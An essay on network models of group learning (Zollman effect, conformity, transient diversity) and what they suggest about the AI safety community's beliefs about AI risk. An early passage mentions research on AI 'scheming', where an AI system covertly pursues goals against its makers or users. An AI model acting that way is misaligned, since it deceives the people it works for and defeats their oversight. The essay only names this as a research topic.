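# Network models of group error, and what they imply about communities that form beliefs about AI risk

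## How do network models represent a community that is learning?

Network epistemology is the study of how patterns of communication and trust affect the beliefs a group reaches. It draws on economics, philosophy, computer science and related fields. Many of its results come from mathematical models and computer simulations because, as Zollman explains in the survey *Beliefs and Social Networks*, an experimenter might rearrange who talks to whom among five or ten people, but hardly among ten thousand.

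One of the main questions in network epistemology is whether people who honestly report what they find and reason competently about it, but talk mostly to one another, can end up agreeing on something false. Shared error is usually explained by faults in the individuals, who lied or believed what they wished to believe. Network epistemologists ask whether the pattern of who hears what from whom can lead a group into error even when its members have no such faults.

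Critics and sympathisers alike have put this question to people worried about AI risk, meaning here the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats the overlapping circles who share this worry as a single "AI safety epistemic community". Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, writing from the UK AI Security Institute, reviewed research on "scheming", the covert pursuit by an AI system of goals that conflict with those of its makers or users. They observed that most of the papers came from a small set of overlapping authors in a tight-knit community, and they warned of groupthink. They did not dismiss the danger; they asked for better methods because they take it seriously. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* extends the worry to a whole field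 whose members share funders, forums, friends and sometimes homes. (Transformer, a news outlet, gets most of its own money from one of those funders.)

The concern about AI reaches well beyond that circle. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. So a few friends did not simply invent the worry, but their friendships could still have contributed to their confidence in it. A model of group learning can help examine that possibility.

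### The standard model

Testing whether structure alone can mislead a group requires a model in which nobody lies or miscalculates. The economists Bala and Goyal built one in *Learning from Neighbours* (1998) to study how people choose between actions with unknown payoffs when they can watch their neighbours, typically farmers deciding whether to plant a new crop. The philosopher Kevin Zollman brought the model into the philosophy of science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), with researchers in place of farmers. The version below is from *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall 2017) and stays close to Zollman's.

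Agents are arranged in a network, and linked agents can see each other's results. They all face the same choice between two options, A and B. They know that A succeeds half the time. They also know that B succeeds either slightly more often, at a rate of 0.5 + ε, or slightly less often, at 0.5 − ε, but they don't know which. B is in fact better. Each agent starts with a random credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that B is better. Every round then runs as follows.

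1. Each agent tries the option it currently favours n times: B if its credence is above 0.5, otherwise A.
2. Each agent shares the results with its neighbours.
3. Each agent revises its credence by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, using its own results and those of its neighbours.

In a medical example, A is the established treatment, B is a new one, and n is the number of patients each doctor treats before comparing results with other doctors.

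Economists and philosophers call a choice of this kind a bandit problem, after the slang name for a slot machine. A gambler facing two arms with uncertain payouts learns about an arm only when somebody pulls it. People's current beliefs therefore determine which option they try, and so what evidence will be available later, whereas a newspaper reader receives information whatever they believe. The gambler must also choose between using the arm that looks best and exploring the other in case it is better.

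### One update in full

Let the two possible success rates for B be 0.6 and 0.4. An agent with credence 0.6 favours B, tries it ten times and sees seven successes. Bayes' rule requires the agent to compare how probable that result is on each hypothesis:

(0.6⁷ × 0.4³) / (0.4⁷ × 0.6³) = (0.6 / 0.4)⁴ = 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06

The result is about 5.06 times as likely if B is the better option as if it is not. The agent's starting odds were 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Multiplying by 5.06 gives new odds of about 7.59, which correspond to a credence of 7.59 / 8.59, or about 0.88.

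The exponent, four, is the number of successes minus the number of failures, and with these success rates the update depends on nothing else in the data. Five successes and five failures would have left the agent's credence unchanged. The agent's neighbours also see the seven successes and three failures. A neighbour who had been using A, with a credence of 0.3, moves to about 0.68 and will try B in the next round, so one researcher's good result can lead another to start testing B.

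Misleading results spread through the same links. If the first agent had seen only four successes in ten trials, its credence would have dropped from 0.6 to 0.4, and it would have gone back to A. If B's true success rate is 0.6, a run of ten trials contains more failures than successes about one time in six. With a hundred trials, the chance falls below one in fifty. Misleading results are more common when trials are small or the options are nearly equal, so O'Connor and Weatherall vary n from 1 to 100 and B's success rate from 0.501 to 0.8.

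### How the process ends

Simulations of this basic model end in one of two states. In the first, all the agents agree on B, and their credences climb towards 1 as evidence accumulates. Zollman stops the simulation when every credence exceeds 0.9999. A long enough run of failures could still turn the group away from B, but he ignores this possibility because it is so improbable.

In the second, every credence has fallen below 0.5 and everyone uses A. This is a false consensus, in which every member has settled on the worse option. It is permanent because agents in the bandit problem get data only on options that someone tries, and nobody is trying B. The agents keep collecting results about A, but A succeeds half the time whether B is better or worse, so those results have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and change no one's credence. The group is equally stuck whether its members' credences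 are all 0.49 or all 0.01.

A small example from Zollman shows how quickly this can happen. Four medical researchers give credences of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 to a new treatment being better than the old one. The two with credences above 0.5 test it. The treatment is in fact better, but each gets a result that counts slightly against it. Such a result has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so the chance of both researchers getting one is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. They share their results honestly, and all four researchers update correctly, to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. No credence is now above 0.5, so the group drops the better treatment for good.

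The only lasting error a group can make in this model is to abandon B, the new option, when B is better. If B is worse, the agents who favour it keep testing it, and their failures accumulate until they give it up. Zollman notes that convergence on the right answer is guaranteed in that case. Anyone who applies the model to a real community has to say which of its beliefs corresponds to B, and whether holding that belief leads people to collect evidence that could overturn it.

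In *Learning from Neighbors*, the working-paper version of their article, Bala and Goyal (1996) point out that every member of a finite society could have a run of failures long enough to put them all off B. The chance of this may be minute, but it is never zero. They also prove that in a connected society, where a chain of links joins any two members, everyone ends up with the same long-run payoff. If one option is better than the other, this rules out a lasting split in which some members use B while others stay with A. The remaining questions are how often the group agrees on the wrong option and whether the arrangement of links changes the odds.

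### How competent the agents are

The agents are not perfectly rational. Each agent considers only the next payoff, so it never tries the option that looks worse just to learn about it. It also learns from its neighbours' results but not from their choices, although a neighbour's sudden switch to B might be a sign of good news from further away in the network. Bala and Goyal, who call the agents "bounded Bayesian" because of this second limitation, made both simplifications to keep the mathematics tractable and the focus on the network.

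The first matters more for the question here. One curious researcher at 0.49 who ran another trial of B anyway would break the deadlock, and real scientific communities contain such people. The model shows that honest agents who each do what currently looks best can agree on a falsehood and keep believing it. Agents who valued information for its own sake would be less likely to get stuck.

Other assumptions matter less. Zollman concedes that it is artificial for everyone to know A's success rate exactly and to know that B has only a few possible rates, but says that a model without these assumptions leads to similar conclusions. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) uses such a model. Its agents are uncertain about both options and in effect keep a running tally for each, with α for successes and β for failures. The estimated success rate is α / (α + β). After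 n trials with s successes, α grows by s and β by n − s. The community can still get trapped, because once everybody prefers A, the tally for B stops growing, and a mistakenly low estimate can stay low indefinitely.

### The shapes of networks

Modellers compare a few simple arrangements. In a complete network, every agent is linked to every other. In a cycle, the agents form a ring and each is linked only to the two beside it. A wheel is a ring with one more agent at the hub, linked to all the others. Weatherall and O'Connor add a "clumpy" network, which is two complete networks joined by a single link, and random networks, in which chance decides which links exist.

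The hub of the wheel is Zollman's counterpart to what Bala and Goyal call the "Royal Family", a few agents whom everyone observes. In their example, infinitely many agents stand in a line, and each sees the agent on either side as well as five royals. All start out mildly in favour of B, and each tries it once. If all five royals fail, every agent has seen five failures and at most three successes. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, that is enough to lower any credence in B that started below about 0.69 to less than 0.5. The whole society moves to A in the second round and never returns to B. The chance of this is 0.4⁵, about 1%, however many successes the rest of the line has had.

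This section distinguishes three properties of networks. *Connectivity*, which Zollman calls density, is the share of possible links that exist. *Clustering* is the extent to which a person's contacts are also in contact with one another. One common measure is the share of each member's pairs of contacts who are linked, averaged over all members. *Insularity* is the extent to which a group within a network has many links among its members and few to people outside it. The table gives all three for networks of twelve agents. Insularity is measured by dividing the agents into two groups of six who sit next to one another (in the clumpy network, the two clumps) and counting the links that stay within a group.

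| Network | Links, out of 66 possible | Connectivity | Clustering | Links within a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66 | 100% | 1.00 | 45% |
| Wheel | 22 | 33% | 0.63 | 64% |
| Cycle | 12 | 18% | 0 | 83% |
| Clumpy | 31 | 47% | 0.94 | 97% |

The cycle and the clumpy network both look insular by this count, but the cycle has no clustering and the clumpy network has almost the maximum possible.

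Public discussion often treats clustering, connectivity and insularity as the same thing. Transformer, for example, describes all of the following as insularity: a tight social network of friends and colleagues, close collaboration and fast sharing of information, and a reluctance to work with outsiders. The first is mostly clustering, the second is connectivity inside the group, and only the third is insularity as defined here. Measurements can be misread in the same way. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined co-authorship in AI safety and in AI ethics, which is concerned mainly with present harms such as bias. They found that 83.1% of the links joined authors from the same camp. That figure shows high insularity in both fields, but it doesn't measure how densely either field is connected. The ring of twelve in the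 table also scores 83%, yet it has so few links that removing any two would split it.

The difference affects what advice follows. Advising an insular community to hear more from outsiders means advising it to add links, which would make the larger network containing both groups more connected. Sparser networks reached the truth more often in Zollman's simulations, which would, if anything, count against that advice. But Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that this advantage does not hold when the model's parameters change.

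## When does more communication make a group less accurate?

The claim that sparser networks do better rests on simulations that Zollman published in 2007. He ran the model 10,000 times for each group of three to ten agents, arranged as a cycle, a wheel or a complete network. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, option B succeeded 50.1% of the time and option A 50%, and each agent made 1,000 trials a round.

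Where the three shapes differ, the cycle does best and the complete network does worst. With ten agents, the complete network settles on B in about 89% of runs and the cycle in about 97%. Rosenstock and colleagues call this gap the Zollman effect. The name also refers to the general result that, in some bandit models, sparser networks reach the truth more often than denser ones.

The complete network did even worse than the wheel despite having no hub, so the wheel's hub may not be why it did worse than the cycle. To find out which feature mattered, Zollman simulated every possible network of three to six agents. Among the six-agent networks, connectivity predicted success better than any other common measure, and only clustering significantly improved on that prediction. Groups with fewer links and less clustering were more reliable. Whether a few agents had far more contacts than the rest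 made no difference.

More reliable networks tended to be slower. In four of the five most reliable six-agent networks, removing any link would have split the group in two. The five fastest networks had every possible link or lacked at most three. Success rates for six agents ranged from roughly 80% to 90%, while the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand, and a small gain in reliability sometimes meant a long delay. Zollman didn't say whether to prefer reliability or speed. A community should want fewer links if it must get the answer right however long it takes, and more if it needs a quick answer or its first guesses are probably good.

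In 2010 he repeated the exercise with agents who kept running tallies, as Weatherall and O'Connor's agents later did. After 10,000 rounds the three shapes ranked in the same order as before.

### How bad luck becomes permanent

A success rate of 0.501 makes the problem very hard. In 1,000 trials B produces on average one more success than A, while chance typically moves the count by about 16 in either direction. About 46% of honest batches from B therefore contain fewer than 500 successes and count against it. In a complete network, a lasting error develops like this:

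1. The agents who are testing B happen to get poor results.
2. Everyone sees all of those results at once, so every credence in the group falls together.
3. If even the most optimistic agent drops below 0.5, the whole group uses A in the next round.
4. Nobody tests B any longer, so the false consensus is permanent.

Bad luck is just as common in a sparse network, but only the neighbours of the unlucky agents hear of it. Somebody elsewhere is probably still testing B, and if those tests go well, the results can spread and persuade the agents who gave up to return to B. In Zollman's example of four medical researchers, the most optimistic, with a credence of 0.66, abandoned the better treatment after seeing a colleague's poor result as well as her own. If she had seen only her own result, her credence would have fallen to about 0.56 and she would have run another trial.

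Zollman also measured how much steadier sparse groups are by comparing the complete six-agent network with the most reliable one. After disappointing results from B, four times as many agents changed their choice in the complete network as in the sparse one. When only one agent was still testing B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have no tester left a round later. The lone tester produced the same amount of new evidence in both networks, but in the complete one, evidence shared earlier had left its credence closer to 0.5.

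For the complete network, a short calculation gives the failure rate. All the agents see the same data, so each round multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. The group abandons B only if the evidence against it comes to outweigh the initial confidence of its most optimistic member. Suppose that member starts at 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. The data must then at some point favour "B is worse" by more than 9 to 1. If B is in fact better, the chance that honest data ever go that far wrong is at most one in nine, and it is close to one in nine when each batch carries as little information as it does here. For a top credence of c, the risk is about (1 − c)/c. Averaging over the random starting credences of N agents gives

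∫ ((1 − c)/c) × N cᴺ⁻¹ dc = N/(N − 1) − 1 = 1/(N − 1)

with the integral running from 0 to 1. For ten agents the risk is one in nine, or 11%, which agrees with the 89% success rate in simulations. For a hundred agents it is about 1%. A complete network is thus about as safe as its most confident supporter of B is hard to discourage.

### The stomach ulcer case

Zollman's 2010 paper gave a historical example. Doctors had long disagreed over whether acid or bacteria caused stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, but his staining method was unsuitable for detecting the bacteria in question. On Zollman's account, the study was so widely read and so convincing that researchers abandoned the bacterial hypothesis together and focused on acid for some thirty years. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall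 showed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes most ulcers, and later won a Nobel Prize for it. The story became a favourite illustration of the model because it doesn't require anyone to have been dishonest or careless.

Palmer's 1954 paper could have turned researchers against the bacterial hypothesis only if some still took it seriously. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched a large medical database for English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953 and analysed 162. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. The string "acid" appeared in 145. Well before Palmer's paper, researchers had failed to replicate early claims about particular bacteria, surgeons had had some success treating ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion,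 and many doctors blamed stress. The search leaves out work in other languages and can't establish when the hypothesis lost its following, but it is strong evidence that Palmer's paper did not turn a divided field against the hypothesis.

Radomski and colleagues add that a widely read study reaches more potential critics as well as more people it might persuade. Two researchers had already warned that stains like Palmer's were unsuitable, and Palmer cited their paper. Zollman's agents cannot raise such an objection because they treat every result as a fair sample and never examine the method.

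Another example would be hard to find. Scientists were also slow to accept Mendel's genetics and continental drift, but Radomski and colleagues do not think that widely circulated misleading results explain either case. The model establishes that the Zollman effect is possible, but there is still no convincing example of it from the history of science.

### How far the effect extends

Zollman wrote in 2007 that the ranking of the three networks stayed the same whatever the difference in payoff between the options. Rosenstock and colleagues checked this over a much wider range, with 4 to 100 agents and success rates for B from 0.501 to 0.7. They compared the cycle with the complete network and ran at least 10,000 simulations at each setting. The table shows how the cycle's advantage changes when each agent makes 1,000 trials a round. The third column gives the chance that 1,000 trials of B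 produce fewer than 500 successes.

| Agents | Success rate of B | Chance that a batch misleads | Advantage of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 46% | about 8 points |
| 10 | 0.51 | 25% | under 2 points |
| 10 | 0.525 | 5% | none |
| 100 | 0.501 | 46% | 0.88 points |

With a hundred agents, the complete network succeeded in 99.12% of runs and the cycle succeeded in all of them, but the complete network took an average of 20 rounds and the cycle took 1,977. Few communities would accept waiting about a hundred times as long to raise their success rate by less than one percentage point.

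With ten agents and a success rate of 0.51, the effect also grew as Rosenstock and colleagues cut the number of trials per round, because small samples are misleading more often. The effect therefore appears when the options are nearly equal, the group is small and each round brings little data. Outside those conditions, in most of the range they explored, the two networks were equally accurate, but the cycle was slower. They never found the cycle to be less accurate, so Zollman's ranking may hold everywhere, though in places by margins too small to detect. In his later survey, Zollman writes that the value of diversity depends critically on how hard the problem is.

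These results weaken the case for keeping an insular group apart from outsiders. The Zollman effect concerns how many links a community of a given size should have, but a group that opens itself to outsiders also becomes part of a larger community. Ten agents who are all linked to one another, and to nobody else, fail about 11% of the time when B's success rate is 0.501. Isolation does not make them as reliable as a cycle, because their own network is still complete. If they join ninety others in one complete network, the failure rate falls to about 1%. This comparison assumes that the ninety newcomers bring honest data and their own starting opinions.

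Sparse networks are useful exactly when good data are scarce, and Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it. A community could instead demand larger samples before it accepts or drops a theory, or make sure that somebody keeps testing the less popular option.

### When extra links help

The effect can also reverse when agents explore more often. Rosenstock and colleagues re-examined a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which eight agents choose between a safe option that always pays 0 and a risky one that pays 1 on average. The risky payoff has a standard deviation of 9, so it falls below 0 nearly half the time. Each agent usually picks the option with the better record so far, but with a fixed probability tries the other one. Agents in a cycle earned more than those in a complete network when they explored 5% of the time, but less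 when they explored 35% of the time. Agents who explore often keep testing the risky option even when its record is poor, so there is less need to limit communication to stop them abandoning it, and extra links mostly spread useful data. Both differences shrank as the better option became easier to recognise.

Dishonest participants also change the result. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner took a model like Zollman's and added biased agents, whose only aim is to persuade the scientific community of their view. Rosenstock and colleagues report that more connected networks then did better. One reason may be that extra links reduce the share of an honest agent's evidence that comes from a biased neighbour. In a cycle, that share is a third, counting the agent's own results as another third. In a complete network of ten with one biased member, it is a tenth. A community that suspects some of its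 sources, perhaps because industry pays for them, therefore has reason to want more links even if its problem is hard.

The effect of communication also depends on what people choose to share. Angere and Olsson (2016) used Laputa, a simulation in which agents learn from the world and from one another while estimating how reliable their informants are. They reproduced the harmful effect of density, but also showed that density could improve a group's performance if its members shared only information they judged highly certain and did not repeat old information without new support for it. They attribute the harm partly to a kind of spam, since each added link exposes a group to more low-quality information. They therefore doubt the advice that young scholars should publish early and often. Zollman reports that in a model where agents exchange arguments, whether communication helps depends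 partly on whether they will share arguments against their current position.

### Other ways to keep a rival option alive

A sparse network helps because it keeps some people testing B after others have given up on it. The group needs what Zollman calls transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test rival options and then gives way to agreement. Several other arrangements also produce it, and each has its own drawback.

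Stubbornness can reverse the effect of communication on accuracy. In the model with running tallies, an agent who starts with 3 successes in 4 trials and one who starts with 300 in 400 both estimate a success rate of 0.75. Ten straight failures lower the first estimate to 0.21 but the second only to 0.73. When Zollman let the starting tallies of seven agents run into the thousands, the ranking of the networks reversed and the complete network became the most reliable, because stubborn agents were in no danger of dropping B too soon and needed all the data they could get to change their minds. Dogmatism or isolation alone can keep a group from abandoning a good idea, but the combination can also preserve a bad one almost indefinitely. In the cycle, where stubborn agents also saw little evidence, they often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds.

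Confirmation bias, the tendency to engage more readily with evidence that fits one's existing beliefs, works in much the same way. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor 2022) reviews a model by Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor in which groups with a mild form of this bias did better than groups without it. Biased agents stayed with their theories longer than the evidence warranted, so the group tested more theories thoroughly. A stronger bias split the community into camps that listened only to evidence for their own side. Encouraging the bias would be hard to recommend because nobody knows how to control its strength, and Wu and O'Connor do not recommend it. They do conclude that training people out of a mild bias might have drawbacks for the group.

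Some sources of diversity help only part of a community. In one of Wu's models, academics publish their results, while a small group of industrial researchers reads those results and keeps its own secret. Because the academics have less evidence, they spend longer on inferior options, and the industrial researchers learn from the results. In another model, a dominant group ignores a marginalised group's results. The marginalised group sees everyone's results and reaches the truth more often, while the dominant group does worse. Wu and O'Connor consider both outcomes harmful. They would correct the first by requiring industry to share its research and the second by promoting the marginalised group's work.

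Wu and O'Connor also reject Zollman's original method, which is to limit communication. Scientists want to communicate, and it isn't clear how anyone would stop them, except by holding fewer conferences or slowing down journals. If the problem turned out to be easy, limiting communication would delay the community for no benefit, and if communication fell too far, the community might never agree. Wu and O'Connor make an exception for temporary isolation. The Event Horizon Telescope project, which produced images of a black hole, had four teams process the data separately before they compared their pictures. Because the teams had not influenced one another, their agreement was better evidence that the image was right. However, this isolation protected a variety of tests of one question, whereas the bandit models are about a variety of theories.

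Wu and O'Connor's preferred solution starts from decision theory's advice for a single gambler, which is to mostly use the option that looks best and occasionally try the others, perhaps less and less often. A community could do the same by arranging for a few laboratories to keep working on the less promising theory and report what they find. Nobody would need to be stubborn or badly informed, and researchers could even agree about which theory was more likely to be true.

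Researchers may not work on unpromising options if left to themselves. The work takes up a researcher's time and may end their career, while everyone benefits from the result, so each researcher has a reason to leave it to the others. Wu and O'Connor therefore look to funding bodies, which could reserve a smaller amount of money for unpopular approaches, protect laboratories that pursue them with long grants, or choose among reasonable proposals by lottery. This requires somebody who knows what everyone is doing, and a field with many separate funders may have no such person. It also requires some agreement about which ideas deserve a small amount of funding.

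Diversity has drawbacks too, however it arises. While a community explores, some members use a worse option, which in medicine means that some patients get a worse treatment. Research ethics allows doctors to enrol patients in a trial only if the doctors are uncertain which treatment is better, so a trial may be ruled out even if the group would learn a great deal from it. Outsiders can also exploit prolonged disagreement. Tobacco companies funded research on asbestos to keep open the question of what was causing lung disease.

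Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared several of these influences, including network density, community size and the strength of members' initial beliefs. They found that reducing connectivity was only one way to avoid settling too early on a bad theory. They also found that gains in accuracy often required a large increase in resources, and comparing success rates alone would not show this.

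How much diversity is worth maintaining depends on the type of problem. In a bandit problem, the options are fixed from the start, and a group can eventually learn that one is worse and drop it permanently. Wu and O'Connor point out that a drug can be worse than its rival when given alone yet extremely effective in combination with another treatment. A community that rightly abandoned the drug would never find the combination. When discoveries build on one another in this way, it can be worth continuing with an approach that everybody correctly regards as inferior.

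### Researchers who hold two theories at once

Disagreement can also exist within a single researcher who keeps a rival theory in mind. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) models such researchers, drawing on the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's argument that the failures of an accepted theory often become visible only beside an incompatible alternative. The model's "pluralist" agents hold two theories, with a degree of support for each and separate estimates of the quantities involved. "Monist" agents have a single set of estimates and can only adjust it.

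Eighteenth-century chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly release, expected a solid to lose mass when it burned. The oxygen theory predicts that it gains mass. In one simulation, sixteen pluralist agents in a complete network saw evidence of mass loss for 80 rounds and then evidence of mass gain. Because support for phlogiston had built up, the agents went through a period of uncertainty before they settled on oxygen. A monist's estimate of the mass change would also shift, but the model would not represent this as one explanation replacing another.

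Pluralist agents can tell one another what each theory predicts, which theory they favour, or both, and the choice made a large difference. In a second simulation, eight agents saw only changes in mass and eight saw only the uptake of gas, for which both theories predict the same average. When the groups shared only predictions, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers oxygen, even though they were in contact throughout. When they also shared which theory they favoured, both groups came to favour oxygen. In a third simulation, four well-informed agents shared a complete network with twenty who received only weak evidence of the change in mass. The twenty came to favour oxygen within the 600 rounds only if agents shared which theory they favoured. Sharing predictions as well made this happen faster and made the agents' estimates more accurate.

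When Hallgren and colleagues varied the network, support for oxygen spread fastest in a complete network and in a wheel with a well-informed agent at the hub. It spread more slowly between two clusters, and in a cycle it was still rising when the simulation ended. Dense connections look good here because the best-informed agents were right, but the same links would also spread a mistaken verdict.

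The model also doesn't test whether pluralists would escape the trap in Zollman's simulations. Its agents receive observations whatever they believe, so a community that has turned against a theory still gets evidence that could revive it. As a next step, Hallgren and colleagues propose letting agents choose their own experiments. A simulation would need that change to show whether researchers who keep a disfavoured theory in mind would also keep testing it.

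## What happens when members want to act like their neighbours?

Every agent so far has used the option it believed to be better, but people often don't. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked subjects to judge the lengths of lines alongside a group of his accomplices, who all gave the same obviously wrong answer. The subjects gave the wrong answer too about 30% of the time. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 subjects and five accomplices per group, and found an error rate of 33%. When they paid for correct answers, the rate fell to 25%. Subjects went along with the group on political opinions 38% of the time.

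A subject who sees the right answer but gives the wrong one keeps useful evidence from everyone else. People in an information cascade imitate others because they infer that those others know something, whereas a conformist may want to match the group even when they learn nothing from it.

### The conformity model

Weatherall and O'Connor added this motive to the bandit model with running tallies. Their agents still share results with their neighbours, but they also notice which option each neighbour used in the last round and expect the same again. If *a* neighbours used A and *b* used B, an agent's payoffs are

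payoff of A = E(A) + k(a − b)

payoff of B = E(B) + k(b − a)

where E is the success rate the agent estimates from its tallies. The conformity parameter, k, is the weight the agent gives to acting as its neighbours do. The agent takes the option with the higher payoff, so it uses B only if

E(B) − E(A) > 2k(a − b)

Each extra neighbour on A's side therefore adds 2k to the advantage that B must appear to have.

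In an example with k = 0.02, five doctors are all in contact with each other. Two correctly estimate that the new treatment B works 55% of the time and the old treatment A 50%. The other three think A is better. The first results are too few to change anyone's ranking.

1. In the first round there is no earlier behaviour to match, so all five follow their own beliefs and two of them use B.
2. Each of those two now sees three colleagues using A and one using B. A is worth 0.50 + 0.04 = 0.54 to them and B is worth 0.55 − 0.04 = 0.51, so both change to A. The three who prefer A have two colleagues on each side, so they feel no net pressure and carry on.
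3. From then on every doctor sees four colleagues using A. To the two who favour B, A is worth 0.58 and B only 0.47. They would go back to B only if it seemed better by more than 0.16.

Nobody tests B again, so the three sceptics never get the results that might have persuaded them. In Zollman's simulations, a group stops testing B because nobody favours it any longer. Here the testing stops even though two of the five members correctly favour B.

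### Acting alike without thinking alike

Without conformity, people in this model always act on their beliefs, and groups end in one of two states. Weatherall and O'Connor find five stable outcomes when conformity is added.

| Outcome | What members do | What members believe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct consensus | All use B | All favour B |
| Incorrect consensus | All use A | All favour A |
| Correct with disagreement | All use B | Some privately favour A |
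| Incorrect with disagreement | All use A | Some privately favour B |
| Polarization | One subgroup uses B and another uses A | Beliefs mostly follow the split, but some who use A may favour B |

Polarization can last only in some networks. In a cycle, an agent on the border between users of A and users of B has one neighbour in each group. Their pressures cancel, the agent sees results for both options, and in time it chooses B, so the border moves. In a complete network, everyone sees all the results and is under almost the same pressure, so a split can't last there either.

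A split can last in the clumpy network, where only one link joins the two clumps. Suppose each clump has five members, one clump using B and the other using A. The member of the A clump who holds the link sees good results for B from the other clump and comes to believe B is better. But four of this agent's neighbours use A and only one uses B, so B must seem better by 6k for the agent to switch. If the true gap is 0.05, any k above about 0.008 keeps the agent on A. Agents pass on only the results of their own trials, so the other four never hear about B's success.

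When k is large enough, 25% to 50% of runs on clumpy networks end in polarization. Two clumps that each chose an option by coin toss would differ half the time, so 50% is what one would expect if the clumps hardly influenced each other. Polarization is more common when the options are hard to tell apart and when each round brings little data. It is also common in "small-world" networks, which, like many human networks, have tight cliques and a few long-distance links.

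A whole subgroup can keep using A even when its members all know that B is better. This happens if each member has a contact outside who uses B but more contacts inside who use A. More evidence would not help such a group, because its members already have accurate beliefs and would need to switch to B together.

### What conformity costs

Weatherall and O'Connor used random connected networks of ten agents in their main simulations, with a success rate of 0.55 for B and five trials per agent per round. They ran about 10,000 simulations at each setting.

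| k | Everyone uses B | Everyone uses A | Polarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 44% | 1% |

Under the payoff rule with k = 0.0005, nine unanimous neighbours can outweigh an apparent advantage of at most 0.009, so an agent who knows the true gap of 0.05 ignores them. At k = 0.1, a majority of one outweighs an advantage of 0.2, so the same agent follows any majority among its neighbours and relies on the evidence only when they are evenly split.

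Agents who cared only about matching one another would settle on B half the time, because their starting beliefs are random and they would have no other reason to prefer either option. A success rate of 55% is not much better. Adding options makes this clearer. With k = 0.5, groups found the best of three options in 34% of runs, the best of four in 25% and the best of five in 19%, about as often as if they had chosen at random. With k = 0, they found the best of five in more than 88% of runs. Strongly conformist groups that use the better option are therefore often right by luck.

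Conformist groups also look more united than they are. At k = 0.1, all ten agents acted alike in 99% of runs, but all ten held the same belief in only about 16%. In roughly five out of six groups that acted unanimously, at least one agent privately disagreed, which affects how much evidence a conformist consensus provides.

The shape of the network makes little difference at k = 0.0005 but a large one at k = 0.1, where groups in a cycle chose B in 87% of runs and groups in a wheel in only 57%. Weatherall and O'Connor point to the wheel's hub, which has the most influence and is also under the most pressure. The number of neighbours each agent has may also matter. In a wheel of ten, the hub has nine neighbours and every other agent has three, so no agent's neighbours can be evenly split. In a cycle, each agent has two neighbours, and an agent whose neighbours choose differently from each other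 is free to follow the evidence.

These results assume that agents never try an option out of curiosity. Weatherall and O'Connor also let agents occasionally ignore their neighbours and act on their own beliefs. This had hardly any effect when it was rare, but when it was more common it made groups more accurate, because agents who privately favoured B sometimes tested it and their neighbours saw the results. Conformity still did harm in most networks, but a high level of it could now help in the complete network, because agents who privately held a minority belief and occasionally tested it preserved some transient diversity.

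### When mistakes are expensive

Conformity does less damage when B is much better than A, because misleading data are rarer and a large difference in payoff can outweigh the pressure to conform. If the new treatment in the five-doctor example worked 70% of the time, a doctor who knew this would see an advantage of 0.20, which is above the 0.16 needed to go against four colleagues.

The payoff that matters is the one to the person choosing. One of two examples Weatherall and O'Connor give from the history of medicine is Ignaz Semmelweis, who in 1846 began working at a maternity clinic in Vienna where student doctors treated the patients. About 10% of the women died of childbed fever, compared with 3% to 4% in the clinic next door, which trained midwives. After a colleague cut himself during an autopsy and died of a similar illness, Semmelweis suspected that the students were carrying something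 from corpses to patients. He made them wash their hands, and deaths fell sharply. Other doctors took offence at the suggestion that their hands were unclean and refused to follow him.

Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, an English aristocrat, had more success promoting variolation, which she had seen in Turkey in the early 1700s. It involved putting pus from a smallpox infection into a scratch, which usually caused a mild illness and then immunity. English physicians resisted it. Her doctor, Charles Maitland, had overseen the procedure on her son and knew it worked, but he was reluctant to perform it in front of British colleagues. He was in the position of the two doctors who favour B and use A. Then in 1722 Princess Caroline had two of her daughters variolated, and the practice spread quickly among the nobility.

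A doctor in Vienna who didn't wash his hands put his patients at risk but not himself, whereas parents in London faced a smallpox outbreak that could kill their own children within weeks. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest that this direct danger helped people overcome their hesitation. Caroline's position also helped, because she had the influence of a hub but faced much less pressure to conform than a hub in the model, where influence always runs both ways.

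Weatherall and O'Connor add that many false beliefs that persist today, such as those about climate change or evolution, do little harm in the near future to the people who hold them. Likewise, someone who greatly overestimates or underestimates AI risk may not suffer for it for years, while disagreeing with colleagues can be awkward straight away.

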